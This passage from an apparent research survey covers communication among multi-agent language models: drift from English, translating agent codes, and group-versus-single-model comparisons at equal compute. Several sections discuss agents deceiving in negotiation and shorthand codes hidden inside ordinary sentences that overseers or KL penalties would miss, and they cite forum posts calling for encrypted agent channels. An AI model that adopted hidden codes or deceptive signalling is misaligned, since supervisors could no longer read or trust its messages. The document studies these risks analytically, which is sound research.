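These remedies reduced the drift but didn't remove it. Perplexity, one measure of the drift, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test dialogues after reward training, which means the model predicted human sentences less well. Lewis and colleagues caution that part of this change may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. All versions of the agent could still negotiate with people.

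Agents could also deceive in readable English. Some pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. A supervisor could understand such a message and still misjudge the agent's aims.

### Signalling without listening

When agents exchange an unfamiliar code, the first step is to find out whether they are communicating at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which a message depends on what the sender saw or is about to do, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does.

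The team trained pairs of agents on games in which both could see a table of rewards for every combination of their actions. The agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The rewards changed every round, so each agent had a reason to find out what the other would do.

A measure called speaker consistency compares an agent's messages $m$ with its own next actions $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

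The measure is zero if an agent's messages reveal nothing about its actions. In the smallest game it was 0.202, and examining the messages by hand also suggested that one agent was announcing its plans. But changing the message made practically no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of test games, and in 99.9% of those for the largest game.

Lowe and colleagues then trained the agents with every message replaced by a random one before it reached the other agent. No information could pass between the agents, yet speaker consistency was still 0.198. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two were correlated. When the agents had separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. The receiver also had little reason to listen, because it could predict the other agent's action about as well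 from the reward table as from the message.

These messages indicated what the sender would do, but they played no part in coordinating the agents. Someone who read the logs could therefore have decoded the messages correctly and still misunderstood how the agents worked together.

An agent can also be listening to a signal even when its actions don't correlate with it. Suppose the refund agent pays small claims and refuses large ones after the signal "7", and does the reverse after "3". If half of the claims are small, it pays half of all claims after either signal, so a comparison across all claims finds no connection between signal and action. To detect the connection, an experimenter has to change the signal while keeping the claim the same. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure that does this, called the causal influence of communication.

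Their version covers one symbol and the receiver's next action. If a message has several parts, or affects something the receiver does an hour later, the number of alternatives to test grows quickly, so they suggest testing a sample of messages. They warn against simply deleting messages, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they emptied the cache on MedQA.

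Researchers also disagree about what counts as listening. *Emergent Language* counts an agent as listening if it processes a message and then decides to disregard it. By that definition, an unchanged action doesn't prove that the agent failed to listen. Zhang and Emu applied the distinction to LatentMAS by testing separately whether a message reveals that the sender's answer is correct and whether it changes the receiver's predictions.

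### Translating a message by what a listener would believe

A causal test shows that a message matters, but not what it means. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) developed a way to translate agents' messages into English without any example translations. Their method treats two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the sender saw.

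Let $x_a$ be what the sender sees, $x_b$ what the listener sees, and $z$ the message. The listener's belief is the probability of each possible $x_a$:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

The translation is the human phrase $z'$ whose belief is closest on average:

$$\text{tr}(z) = \arg\min_{z'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\Vert\, \beta(z', x_b)\big) \right]$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that when an agent sends "7 7 3", a file is locked 90% of the time and the server is down 10% of the time. When people say "file locked", those figures are 95% and 5%, and when they say "server down" they are 5% and 95%. The difference is 0.02 for "file locked" and 2.38 for "server down", so the method chooses "file locked".

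Andreas and colleagues considered choosing translations that lead the listener to the same action instead of the same belief. In their example, one language has a name for every shape and the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. As a translation of "hexagon", "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about the shape, but only "few" makes it pull the correct lever. A translation chosen for the action it produces can therefore be false. The researchers preferred to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents.

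They also proved that accurate beliefs limit the loss in performance. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1 and a listener that always makes the best choice given its beliefs, a translation with an average difference of at most $D$ lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. For $D = 0.02$, the limit is 0.2.

The agents sent vectors instead of separate signals. The test was to read a message and choose which of two situations its sender had been in. The method did well when agents had to identify a color or a picture of a bird, but much worse in a driving game where two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross the same area without colliding.

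| Sender and listener in the driving game | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent to agent, in their own code | 85 |
| Human to simulated human, in English | 77 |
| Human to agent, translated | 61 |
| Agent to simulated human, translated | 57 |
| Random translation | 50 |

The simulated human was a model fitted to records of people playing the game, and it matched real people's judgments 77% of the time. Agents and people finished the driving task in 67% of games with translated messages and 64% with random translations.

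The method needs records of people who have played the same game, and it can only translate messages into phrases those people used. If agents distinguish ten kinds of locked file and people have one phrase for all of them, the best translation leaves out the difference. The researcher also needs to know how likely the agent is to send each message in each situation. Further training could change these probabilities, which would make the dictionary out of date.

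### Shorthand between language models

Language models already know human language, so they have less need to invent a code than networks trained from scratch. But training can still reward shorthand. Suppose two agents earn 1 point for each solved task and lose 0.001 for every token they send. Replacing a twelve-token warning about the slow bank with a single agreed token cuts the penalty from 0.012 to 0.001, so training favors the single token if the partner acts correctly on either. Even without a penalty for length, a reward based only on the outcome gives no advantage to messages that people can read.

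People shorten their messages for similar reasons. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly discuss the same abstract figure. A long description of a skater with outstretched arms becomes "the ice skater". In a drawing version of the task, pictures turn into arbitrary marks that outsiders can't read.

To keep a language model close to human text, developers often subtract a penalty from its reward:

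$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy that writes normally, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agents use their agreed token with probability 0.9 where the earlier copy would use it with probability 0.001. With $\beta = 0.05$, each use adds about $0.05 \times \ln 900 \approx 0.34$ to the penalty, far more than the 0.011 it saves in length.

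The penalty discourages unlikely text, but it doesn't check what the text means to the agents. Two agents could use a common sentence such as "the order looks fine" to mean that a file is locked, and the earlier copy would still rate it as likely. Paraphrasing is a useful test for such codes. If an experimenter rewords a message without changing its ordinary meaning and the receiver starts making mistakes, the original wording probably carried extra information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar check on their explanations of hidden states. Paraphrasing would miss a code that depends on the ordinary meaning of a sentence, because a good paraphrase preserves that meaning.

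In early 2026, some posts on the agent forum Moltbook called for a secret language or for encrypted channels that people couldn't read. Kahn argues that these posts have little in common with the 2017 drift. The Moltbook agents ran on models whose weights no longer changed, so succeeding at private communication could not have trained them to do it. Their training text probably included science fiction, people's requests to move to private messages, and news coverage of the Facebook experiment. A researcher who checked three widely shared screenshots found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and that the post in the third did not exist.

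Agents with fixed weights can still learn a code, either by picking up a convention from their context or by writing one into a shared file for others to use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that groups of language-model agents settle on common conventions through interaction, and the agents on the July 2026 message board used shorthand. Such conventions are easier to study than those stored in weights, because the messages that established them may still be in the log.

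Recent experiments have also directly trained communication between language models. In one, by Gazzaev and colleagues, diffusion-model agents learned to exchange vectors suited to a single task. The experiment doesn't show how quickly agents that start in English would drift away from it if training rewarded only results. The 2017 experiment is still the clearest example of such drift described here, but it used small networks trained for a single game.

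Kahn expects private codes to become more likely if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, especially for agents that keep learning while they work together. This is reasonable because those agents would have a reason to change their language and a way to make the change last. How much their language changed would depend partly on whether developers also rewarded them for staying readable.

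### Two voice agents that switched to sound

At a hackathon in early 2025, developers demonstrated two voice agents that began a conversation in English and switched to rapid tones like those of an old modem once each had confirmed that the other was also an AI. The agents had not learned this code, though it is easy to mistake for a learned one. Xie and Alanwar note that no human listener could follow the sounds. They consider the switch reasonable because speech carries only about 39 bits per second and machines need not stay within that limit.

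The tones in the demonstration, known as GibberLink, came from ggwave, a published open-source program that turns text into sound and back again, and not from the agents themselves. The developers had built in the option to switch to them. Anyone with a clear recording and the same program can recover the text, without having to watch what the agents do or work out what each signal means.

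## Comparing groups with single models at equal computation

Agents that work together use computation that a single model could have used on the same task, whether they exchange English, caches or a learned code. A group of $K$ agents that talks for $T$ rounds calls the model about $KT$ times. If the group beats one quick answer from a single model, the gain may come from communication, but the extra calls alone could also explain it.

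Extra calls to a model help even when the copies don't communicate. Suppose a model has to choose between two possible causes of the web shop's double charge, and chooses correctly 60% of the time. If the developer asks it five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is correct 68% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A group of five copies should therefore have to beat a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens.

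### What a debate costs in single answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out the number of votes in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a November 2026 paper that proposes rules for fair comparisons. Suppose that a prompt has $c$ tokens and an answer has $\ell$. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the $K-1$ others, so the whole debate uses

$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

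tokens. Dividing by the cost of one answer, $c+\ell$, gives the number of single answers that the same tokens would buy:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

With five agents, two rounds, and prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, $r$ is 0.5. The first round uses 5,000 tokens. In the second, each agent reads its prompt and the other four agents' answers, then writes a new answer, which takes 3,000 tokens per agent and 15,000 in total. The debate therefore uses 20,000 tokens, enough for 20 single answers, which matches the formula: $10 + 1 \cdot 5 \cdot 4 \cdot 0.5 = 20$. A third round raises the total to 35 answers. If agents reread all earlier messages every round, including their own, three rounds use as many tokens as 52.5 single answers.

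The budgets don't always have to be equal. A comparison can show that a group gained something from communicating only if the single model had at least as many tokens as the group. But if a single model does as well with fewer tokens, that rules out an advantage for the group at its own budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists tokens as one of six resources, along with thinking tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. A group can save time but waste tokens, so researchers should decide which resource to match before they see the results.

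### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reexamined 516 group configurations from nine published studies. The table shows the group's accuracy minus the single model's, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1.

| What the single model was allowed | Mean difference |
|---|---|
| One quick answer | −0.032 |
| Several samples | −0.051 |
| A matched resource, such as thinking tokens | −0.012 |
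| Several samples or a matched resource, combined | −0.042 |

The groups did slightly worse than even one quick answer from a single model, but nearly all of that deficit comes from one study, which supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons. It is more informative to see how the results change when the single model can sample repeatedly. In 53 of the 123 cases where a group beat one quick answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline, the group's lead then disappeared. In all eight studies with sampled or matched baselines, groups did worse on average than the single model. The ninth study, which compared accuracy at roughly similar cost, found a gain of 0.020 for groups.

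The mean of −0.042 describes these nine studies and can't be used as an estimate for groups in general, because six of them were intended as skeptical checks of claims about groups and the first five were included in the audit without a systematic search.

In one of the nine, debate did better than a single run but worse than a vote, so the conclusion depends on the baseline. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran five copies of a model on seven tests and repeated the experiment with a second model. Average accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.715 after two rounds of debate and 0.747 for a vote. The vote used the answers the agents gave before the debate, so it took less computation than debating.

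The vote scored higher than debate on average, but debate did better in six of the 14 combinations of model and test. Much of the overall difference comes from the arithmetic test, where one model scored 0.99 with a vote and 0.76 with debate. Without that test, the vote's average lead falls from about 0.03 to about 0.01, but debate still uses more computation and doesn't score higher on average.

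Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like a count of votes, and the agent adds the answers it sees from others. Suppose an agent has three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It sees the answer of a second agent with the same belief. That answer is right with probability 0.6, which raises the first agent's belief to 4/6, and wrong with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The expected belief is

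$$0.6 \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

In this model, debate shifts individual agents but does not change the average. The model does not allow for an agent recognizing a good argument. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

Debate can also make errors harder to notice. In an experiment for *PACE*, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They answered 56.7% correctly, statistically indistinguishable from the 58.1% for a 16-sample vote, which used fewer tokens. But the debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never talked. A supervisor who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have accepted far more wrong ones from the debaters than from the separate agents.

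### Thinking tokens and tool tasks

The audit includes two studies that set the same limit for groups and single models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) caps thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to work through a problem, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Its questions require several facts that depend on each other. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions. In the sequential group, a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and a final agent combines the results.

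| Cap on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential group | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

A cap of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. The groups may have led at that cap because they made extra calls, which also produced text that the cap didn't count. At higher caps, the single model was ahead on average, even though the cap favored the groups by not counting the messages they read.

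One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.470 with debate and 0.419 alone on the harder set of questions, under a cap of 5,000 tokens. A single Gemini model scored 0.455 when given an added instruction to analyze the question before answering, so part of debate's advantage probably came from getting the model to use more of its token allowance. Tran and Kiela warn that they could only approximately control how many thinking tokens Gemini used.

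In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in both directions. They tested 260 configurations on six kinds of task that require tools or repeated action, and matched the maximum number of iterations. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.349 and a group with a coordinator scored 0.631, which is 80.8% higher. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568 and a group of agents working independently scored 0.170, which is 70.0% lower. Every other kind of group also did worse than the single agent on planning.

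The agents' logs help explain the difference. To craft a wall in Minecraft, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. A group had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, though only the crafting was necessary. In finance, a single agent searched for merger news and company filings one after another and ran out of turns before covering enough, while a group could search several sources at once.

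The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Tran and Kiela gave every agent the same multi-hop question and no tools, and each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly added handovers. The finance agents could divide the work into separate searches and bring back information the group did not yet have. In Minecraft planning, steps also depend on earlier ones, and groups did badly there too.

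The studies also matched different resources. Agents with the same limit on iterations can still use different numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 285% for groups with a coordinator compared with a single agent. The finance gain might shrink if the single agent could use as many tokens as the group. But the audit's mean of −0.042 doesn't include the finance result, because the audit took only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues' study, all on software and terminal tasks.

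Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks (*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). This rule is rough, since their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results. If the rule holds, better models will need groups less on today's tasks, but developers will also give them harder tasks, on which a single agent again starts below the threshold.

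### When every agent has the same evidence

Information theory helps explain why dividing a question among agents so often fails to help. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single model could read, and $M$ the messages that agents write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

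A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any that its source lacked. Tran and Kiela conclude from this that a single model that makes perfect use of the full context can do at least as well as any group that works from messages about that context.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for whole conversations. If all the agents start with the same evidence, nothing they write to each other adds information about the answer.

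Discussion can still add computation. A long multiplication problem contains all the information needed to determine the product, but a model may need many steps to find it. A debate gives agents more steps, and one agent may notice another's mistake. The theorem therefore allows a debate to beat one quick answer. It doesn't determine whether a debate or a vote does better with the same number of tokens, which depends on how well real models use the extra steps.

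One agent can hand a task to another without losing important information. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a household task in which one agent explores and reports an object's location, such as an egg on the countertop, and another agent then moves the object. The second agent needs to know only which object to move and where it is, so a one-line report is nearly sufficient.

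Some groups are also equivalent to a single agent that switches between roles. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026), this holds when the agents run the same model, can take turns without losing information, and see the same history with no private memory. Li rewrote three such groups as single calls to GPT-4o-mini. The single calls changed accuracy by −2 to +4 points and used 54% fewer tokens on average. The programming result is weak evidence because that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, and both versions scored 100%. The conversion is impossible when agents hold private information, sample independently or run different models.

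### Three bits and divided evidence

The argument changes when agents have private information, because they can then tell each other something new. Suppose three agents each see one bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The first agent knows only that its bit is 1. The other two bits are equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of ones, so it can only guess. If the second agent reveals its 0, the first still can't do better than guess, because the third bit could make the answer either 0 or 1. Only when the third agent reveals its bit does the answer become certain. In symbols,

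$$I(Y;X_1) = 0, \qquad I(Y;X_1,X_2) = 0, \qquad I(Y;X_1,X_2,X_3) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

In this extreme case of synergy, a vote can't help, because even a thousand answers from agents that never communicate would all be guesses. Three one-bit messages between the agents are enough to solve the problem.

But a single model that receives all three bits can also solve it, without any messages. A group therefore has an advantage when evidence is divided only if something prevents the developer from giving everything to one model. The records might belong to different companies, or there might be too much material to fit in one model's context.

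### Hidden Profile tasks

Agents also have to recognize which of their facts the others need. Psychologists study this with Hidden Profile tasks, in which the facts known to everyone point to a wrong choice and the facts known to only some members point to the right one. According to *Consilience* (2026), a review of such studies found that human groups talked much more about information they all had than about what only one member knew, and that they found the right answer less often than groups with full information.

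Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a version with four candidates and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents all saw the same four criteria, which favored a decoy. Each agent also saw two of six other criteria, which favored the correct candidate.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote among five agents that don't talk | 0.077 |
| Debate | 0.182 |
| Debate in which messages come from other questions | 0.248 |
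| Guessing | 0.250 |
| One model with all the evidence | 0.925 |

Debate beat voting, and extra tokens don't explain the difference. A vote over 30 answers used almost as many tokens as the debate but scored 0.010, because adding votes based on misleading evidence makes the decoy more likely to win. The debate still did worse than guessing. A single model with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

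The agents shared all their evidence, with each mentioning both of its private criteria, in only 6% of questions. They also followed each other. An agent that had chosen the decoy, and saw the other four choose it too, changed its answer only 4.4% of the time. When the messages were irrelevant, it changed its answer 63% of the time, which probably explains why irrelevant messages did less harm than real ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the debate with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens.

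This experiment used a small model and an artificial task, but its result is consistent with a broader test. HiddenBench, the set of 65 such tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), showed persistent failures across 15 models. According to *Consilience*, larger or better-reasoning models were not reliably better at pooling information.

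Despite these failures, agents can sometimes use each other's private facts. Qwen3-8B did so perfectly in the test with made-up names and signal words, but the receiver in that test had no answer of its own and one obvious place to look for it. In a Hidden Profile task, each agent already has a plausible answer and no sign that anything is missing.

### A theory of when groups should win

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) ask when a group can beat the best single agent on the same total budget. They assume that contexts are limited, messages lose information and similar agents tend to make the same mistakes.

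For yes-or-no questions, they measure how far an agent is above chance by $\mu$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. An agent that is right 55% of the time has $\mu = 0.1$. If three such agents make independent errors and a fourth takes their majority answer, the result has

$$\mu' = \frac{3\mu - \mu^3}{2} \approx 0.15$$

The group is now right about 57.5% of the time. Further layers of such votes would increase the signal until it levels off. But if messages preserve only 60% of the signal, each vote arrives with $\mu = 0.06$ and the majority has $\mu' \approx 0.09$, which is less than a single agent had at the start. More layers reduce it further. Shared mistakes weaken voting in a similar way. The phase transition in the paper's title is the sharp boundary between the case where layers of voting increase the signal and the case where they reduce it.

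A group that amplifies the signal must still beat a single agent with the larger budget. Suppose a single agent's $\mu$ grows as $x^{\beta}$ when it gets $x$ times as much computation, and a group's grows as $N^{s}$ with the number of agents $N$. Liu and colleagues show that, before either approach levels off, the group wins exactly when

$$s > \beta$$

In the example with perfect messages, tripling the number of agents multiplies a weak signal by about 1.5, so $s$ is about 0.37. If $\beta$ is 0.2, tripling a single agent's computation multiplies its signal by only 1.25, so the group makes better use of the computation. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the single agent's signal is multiplied by 1.73, and the single agent does better. The advantage of a group therefore depends partly on how quickly the benefit of more thinking time shrinks for a single model.

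Liu and colleagues tested these boundaries in simulations that follow the theory's assumptions, so we don't yet know how well the exponents predict real agents. Using different models to reduce shared mistakes may be less useful than it sounds. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, their errors became less correlated, but the vote improved by only 0.003.

### Long tasks and parallel search

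The information argument assumes that a single model uses its whole context well, and real models often don't. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when a model can't by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still did better than the sequential group. When they replaced 70%, the group was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps made it easier to filter out the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences hurt both, but the single model kept its lead. A group might gain more on tasks that don't fit into one context, which these questions did not test.

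When speed matters, a group can be worthwhile even if it uses more tokens. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes DELM, in which agents take subtasks from a queue and add short reports to a context they all read. Larger groups made more progress on programming tasks in a fixed time. Removing any one of the coordination mechanisms slowed two agents to roughly the speed of one. *AgentFugue* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents for long web searches and gives each agent the same context budget. This makes the comparison between groups fair, but a group's total budget still grows with its size.

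Agents working in parallel on the same material can also do worse than a single agent. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a single agent had a pass score of 60 on one set of tests, while parallel agents unaware of each other scored 19 at almost the same cost. Agents that knew about each other also scored 19. Exchanging messages raised the score to 24 but cost 32% more. On another set, the single agent scored 72 and agents that exchanged messages scored 66, so the drop in score from dividing the work varies a lot.

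The best case for shared state comes from software verification. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and proofs that the programs are correct, which a proof checker then verified. The group splits a proof into smaller goals and works on them in parallel. If an agent finds that its goal can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program, and the system keeps finished proofs that still apply. Every agent can therefore build on what the others have proved.

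In one study, extra computation was better spent on continuing a group of GPT-5 agents that shared progress than on starting a second, independent group from scratch, up to about 1,200 model calls. For an agent that keeps revising its own attempt, starting a second copy became the better choice after only 22 calls. Sharing progress evidently let the group make good use of additional computation for much longer.

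This doesn't mean that the group solved more problems than agents working alone.

| Model, on the Clever benchmark | Independent agents (%) | Group with shared progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

The 16 independent agents had up to 32 turns each, for a total of at most 512 per problem, and the group had up to 1,024. Only Gemini did better as a group than as independent agents. After people divided Heapsort, a difficult sorting algorithm, into three parts, the group produced a complete proof of it with 357 subagents. Gloeckle and colleagues do not report what independent agents would have achieved with the same division and number of calls.

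### Shared weights and long-lived memory

The agents in all these comparisons have fixed weights, and anything they share lasts for only one task. DELM's common context and WybeCoder's finished proofs come closest to a shared memory, but neither comparison measures what a group gains by accumulating knowledge over months.

Tests of longer-lasting sharing have mostly not compared groups with a single model given equal computation. EpiCon's comparison of scores with and without a memory bank excludes the computation for the 1,000 questions used to build the bank. The Group-Evolving Agents study compared two populations of agents, not a group with a single agent. When copies of a model share weights, averaging a training step across them saves time but not computation.

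A fair test would have to cover many tasks and count the computation used for learning. If a group uses a million tokens to build a memory that saves 2,000 tokens per task, it takes 500 tasks to save as many tokens as it used. The single model would need the same opportunity to learn, either by working through the same tasks in sequence and keeping its own notes, or by training on its own results with the same total computation.

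## Measuring whether a group acts as a whole

A group can act as a whole and still do worse than a single model with the same amount of computation. Some researchers therefore ask whether a group's behavior has structure that its members' behavior lacks, rather than how well the group performs.

Suppose two of the web shop's agents each choose between refunds and deliveries every hour. Each agent's log on its own looks like a series of coin flips. But on some days the two always choose the same job, and on other days they always choose different ones. Someone can predict whether the next hour's choices will match only by comparing the two logs.

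### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. If a double charge is equally likely to come from the bank or the browser, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Reading a log that always shows the right cause removes the whole bit, and reading one that is right 90% of the time removes 0.53 bits on average.

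When there are two sources, partial information decomposition splits what they jointly reveal into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$

Either source alone gives the redundant part, only one of them gives each unique part, and only the two together give the synergistic part.

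| What two agents know about the fault | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have read a log that names the cause | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first has read it | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| The cause depends on whether two settings match, and each agent has seen one setting | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

These cases are clear, but in general there are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them separately, usually redundancy. They disagree about which definition to use.

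### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl looked for synergy in a game first designed for groups of people. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing and can't send messages or see each other's guesses. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

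To hit most targets, the agents have to behave differently from each other. Suppose the target is 63. If all ten agents guess 6, the total is 60, and if they all guess 7, it is 70. Agents that all follow the same rule can alternate between these totals forever. They would succeed if seven guessed 6 and three guessed 7, but nobody assigns those roles.

Riedl tested three prompts, each on 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the ability to reason about what others think. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

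### The test and its controls

The main test needs a signal that describes the whole group. Riedl used the group's error $V_t$, which is the sum of the guesses in round $t$ minus the target. For each agent $k$, $X_{k,t}$ is its guess minus an equal share of the target. After sorting all these values into high and low, he computed

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \big[\, I(X_{1,t}; V_{t+1}) + \cdots + I(X_{10,t}; V_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

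The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its own value one round later. The bracket adds up how well each of the ten agents' guesses predicts that later value. If $S$ is positive, the group's error predicts more about its later value than the agents' separate guesses do in total.

For the two agents in the web shop, let $V$ be whether their choices match. The value of $V$ this hour gives about 1 bit of information about its value the next hour, and neither agent's choice alone gives any, so $S$ is about 1.

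A negative $S$ doesn't rule out synergy. If ten agents move together and each perfectly predicts whether the next total is high or low, $S$ is $1 - 10 = -9$, because the formula subtracts the same redundant bit ten times. Riedl therefore used a second test that needs no group signal. It takes two agents at a time and measures the synergy in the information their current guesses give about both of their next guesses.

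Both tests can find patterns in noise when there is little data. If someone tosses two unrelated coins twice each, there is a one-in-four chance that each coin shows one head and one tail. The coins then seem to predict each other perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. It is zero otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.25 bits even though the true value is zero. The guessing games were also short, and about 23% ended before the tenth round.

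To correct for this, Riedl compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but removes any stable roles. Another reorders the rounds, which breaks the connection between earlier and later rounds. He also removed trends over time and, in a stricter check, the behavior expected from simulated agents that follow the midpoint rule without coordinating.

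### What the guessing groups did

The $p$-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ above the shuffled level ($p$) | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error ($p$) | 0.974 | 0.846 | $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

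All three prompts produced signs of synergy, but the evidence was weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt, which produced the best-coordinated groups by other measures. The agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only in those groups, where stable differences between agents were also most common. Synergy alone therefore doesn't mean that agents are working toward a common goal. In the theory-of-mind groups, Riedl also gained little information by adding a third agent's guess to those of the best pair, so the coordination did not depend on complex patterns among three agents.

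The test could not pick out particular groups that acted as a whole. About 3.5% of individual groups had a significant $S$, less than the 5% expected by chance. The positive result comes from pooling the evidence across 600 groups. With the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups had a significant $S$ and the pooled test was not significant.

The results for each prompt also depended on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed only simple time trends, the plain and persona groups passed the test for pairs and the theory-of-mind groups failed it ($p = 0.991$). With the stricter baseline of simulated agents, only the theory-of-mind groups passed ($p = 0.025$). Riedl considers the stricter test more informative and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure on the first test to sparse data. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the agents'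 behavior had some joint structure, but weaker evidence about which prompt creates synergy.

Qwen3 agents sometimes failed to reason correctly about the other agents. When they learned that the total was too low with a guess of 8 and too high with a guess of 9, they looked for a whole number in between, reread the instructions and got stuck in a loop. A change in the other agents' guesses could have explained the feedback. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess in such cases.

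Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better ($p = 0.014$). Riedl does not claim that groups outperform a single agent. A single agent that controlled the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by repeatedly halving the range. The game is hard for groups because each agent controls only part of the total and can't see the others.

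### A proposed standard for claims of emergence

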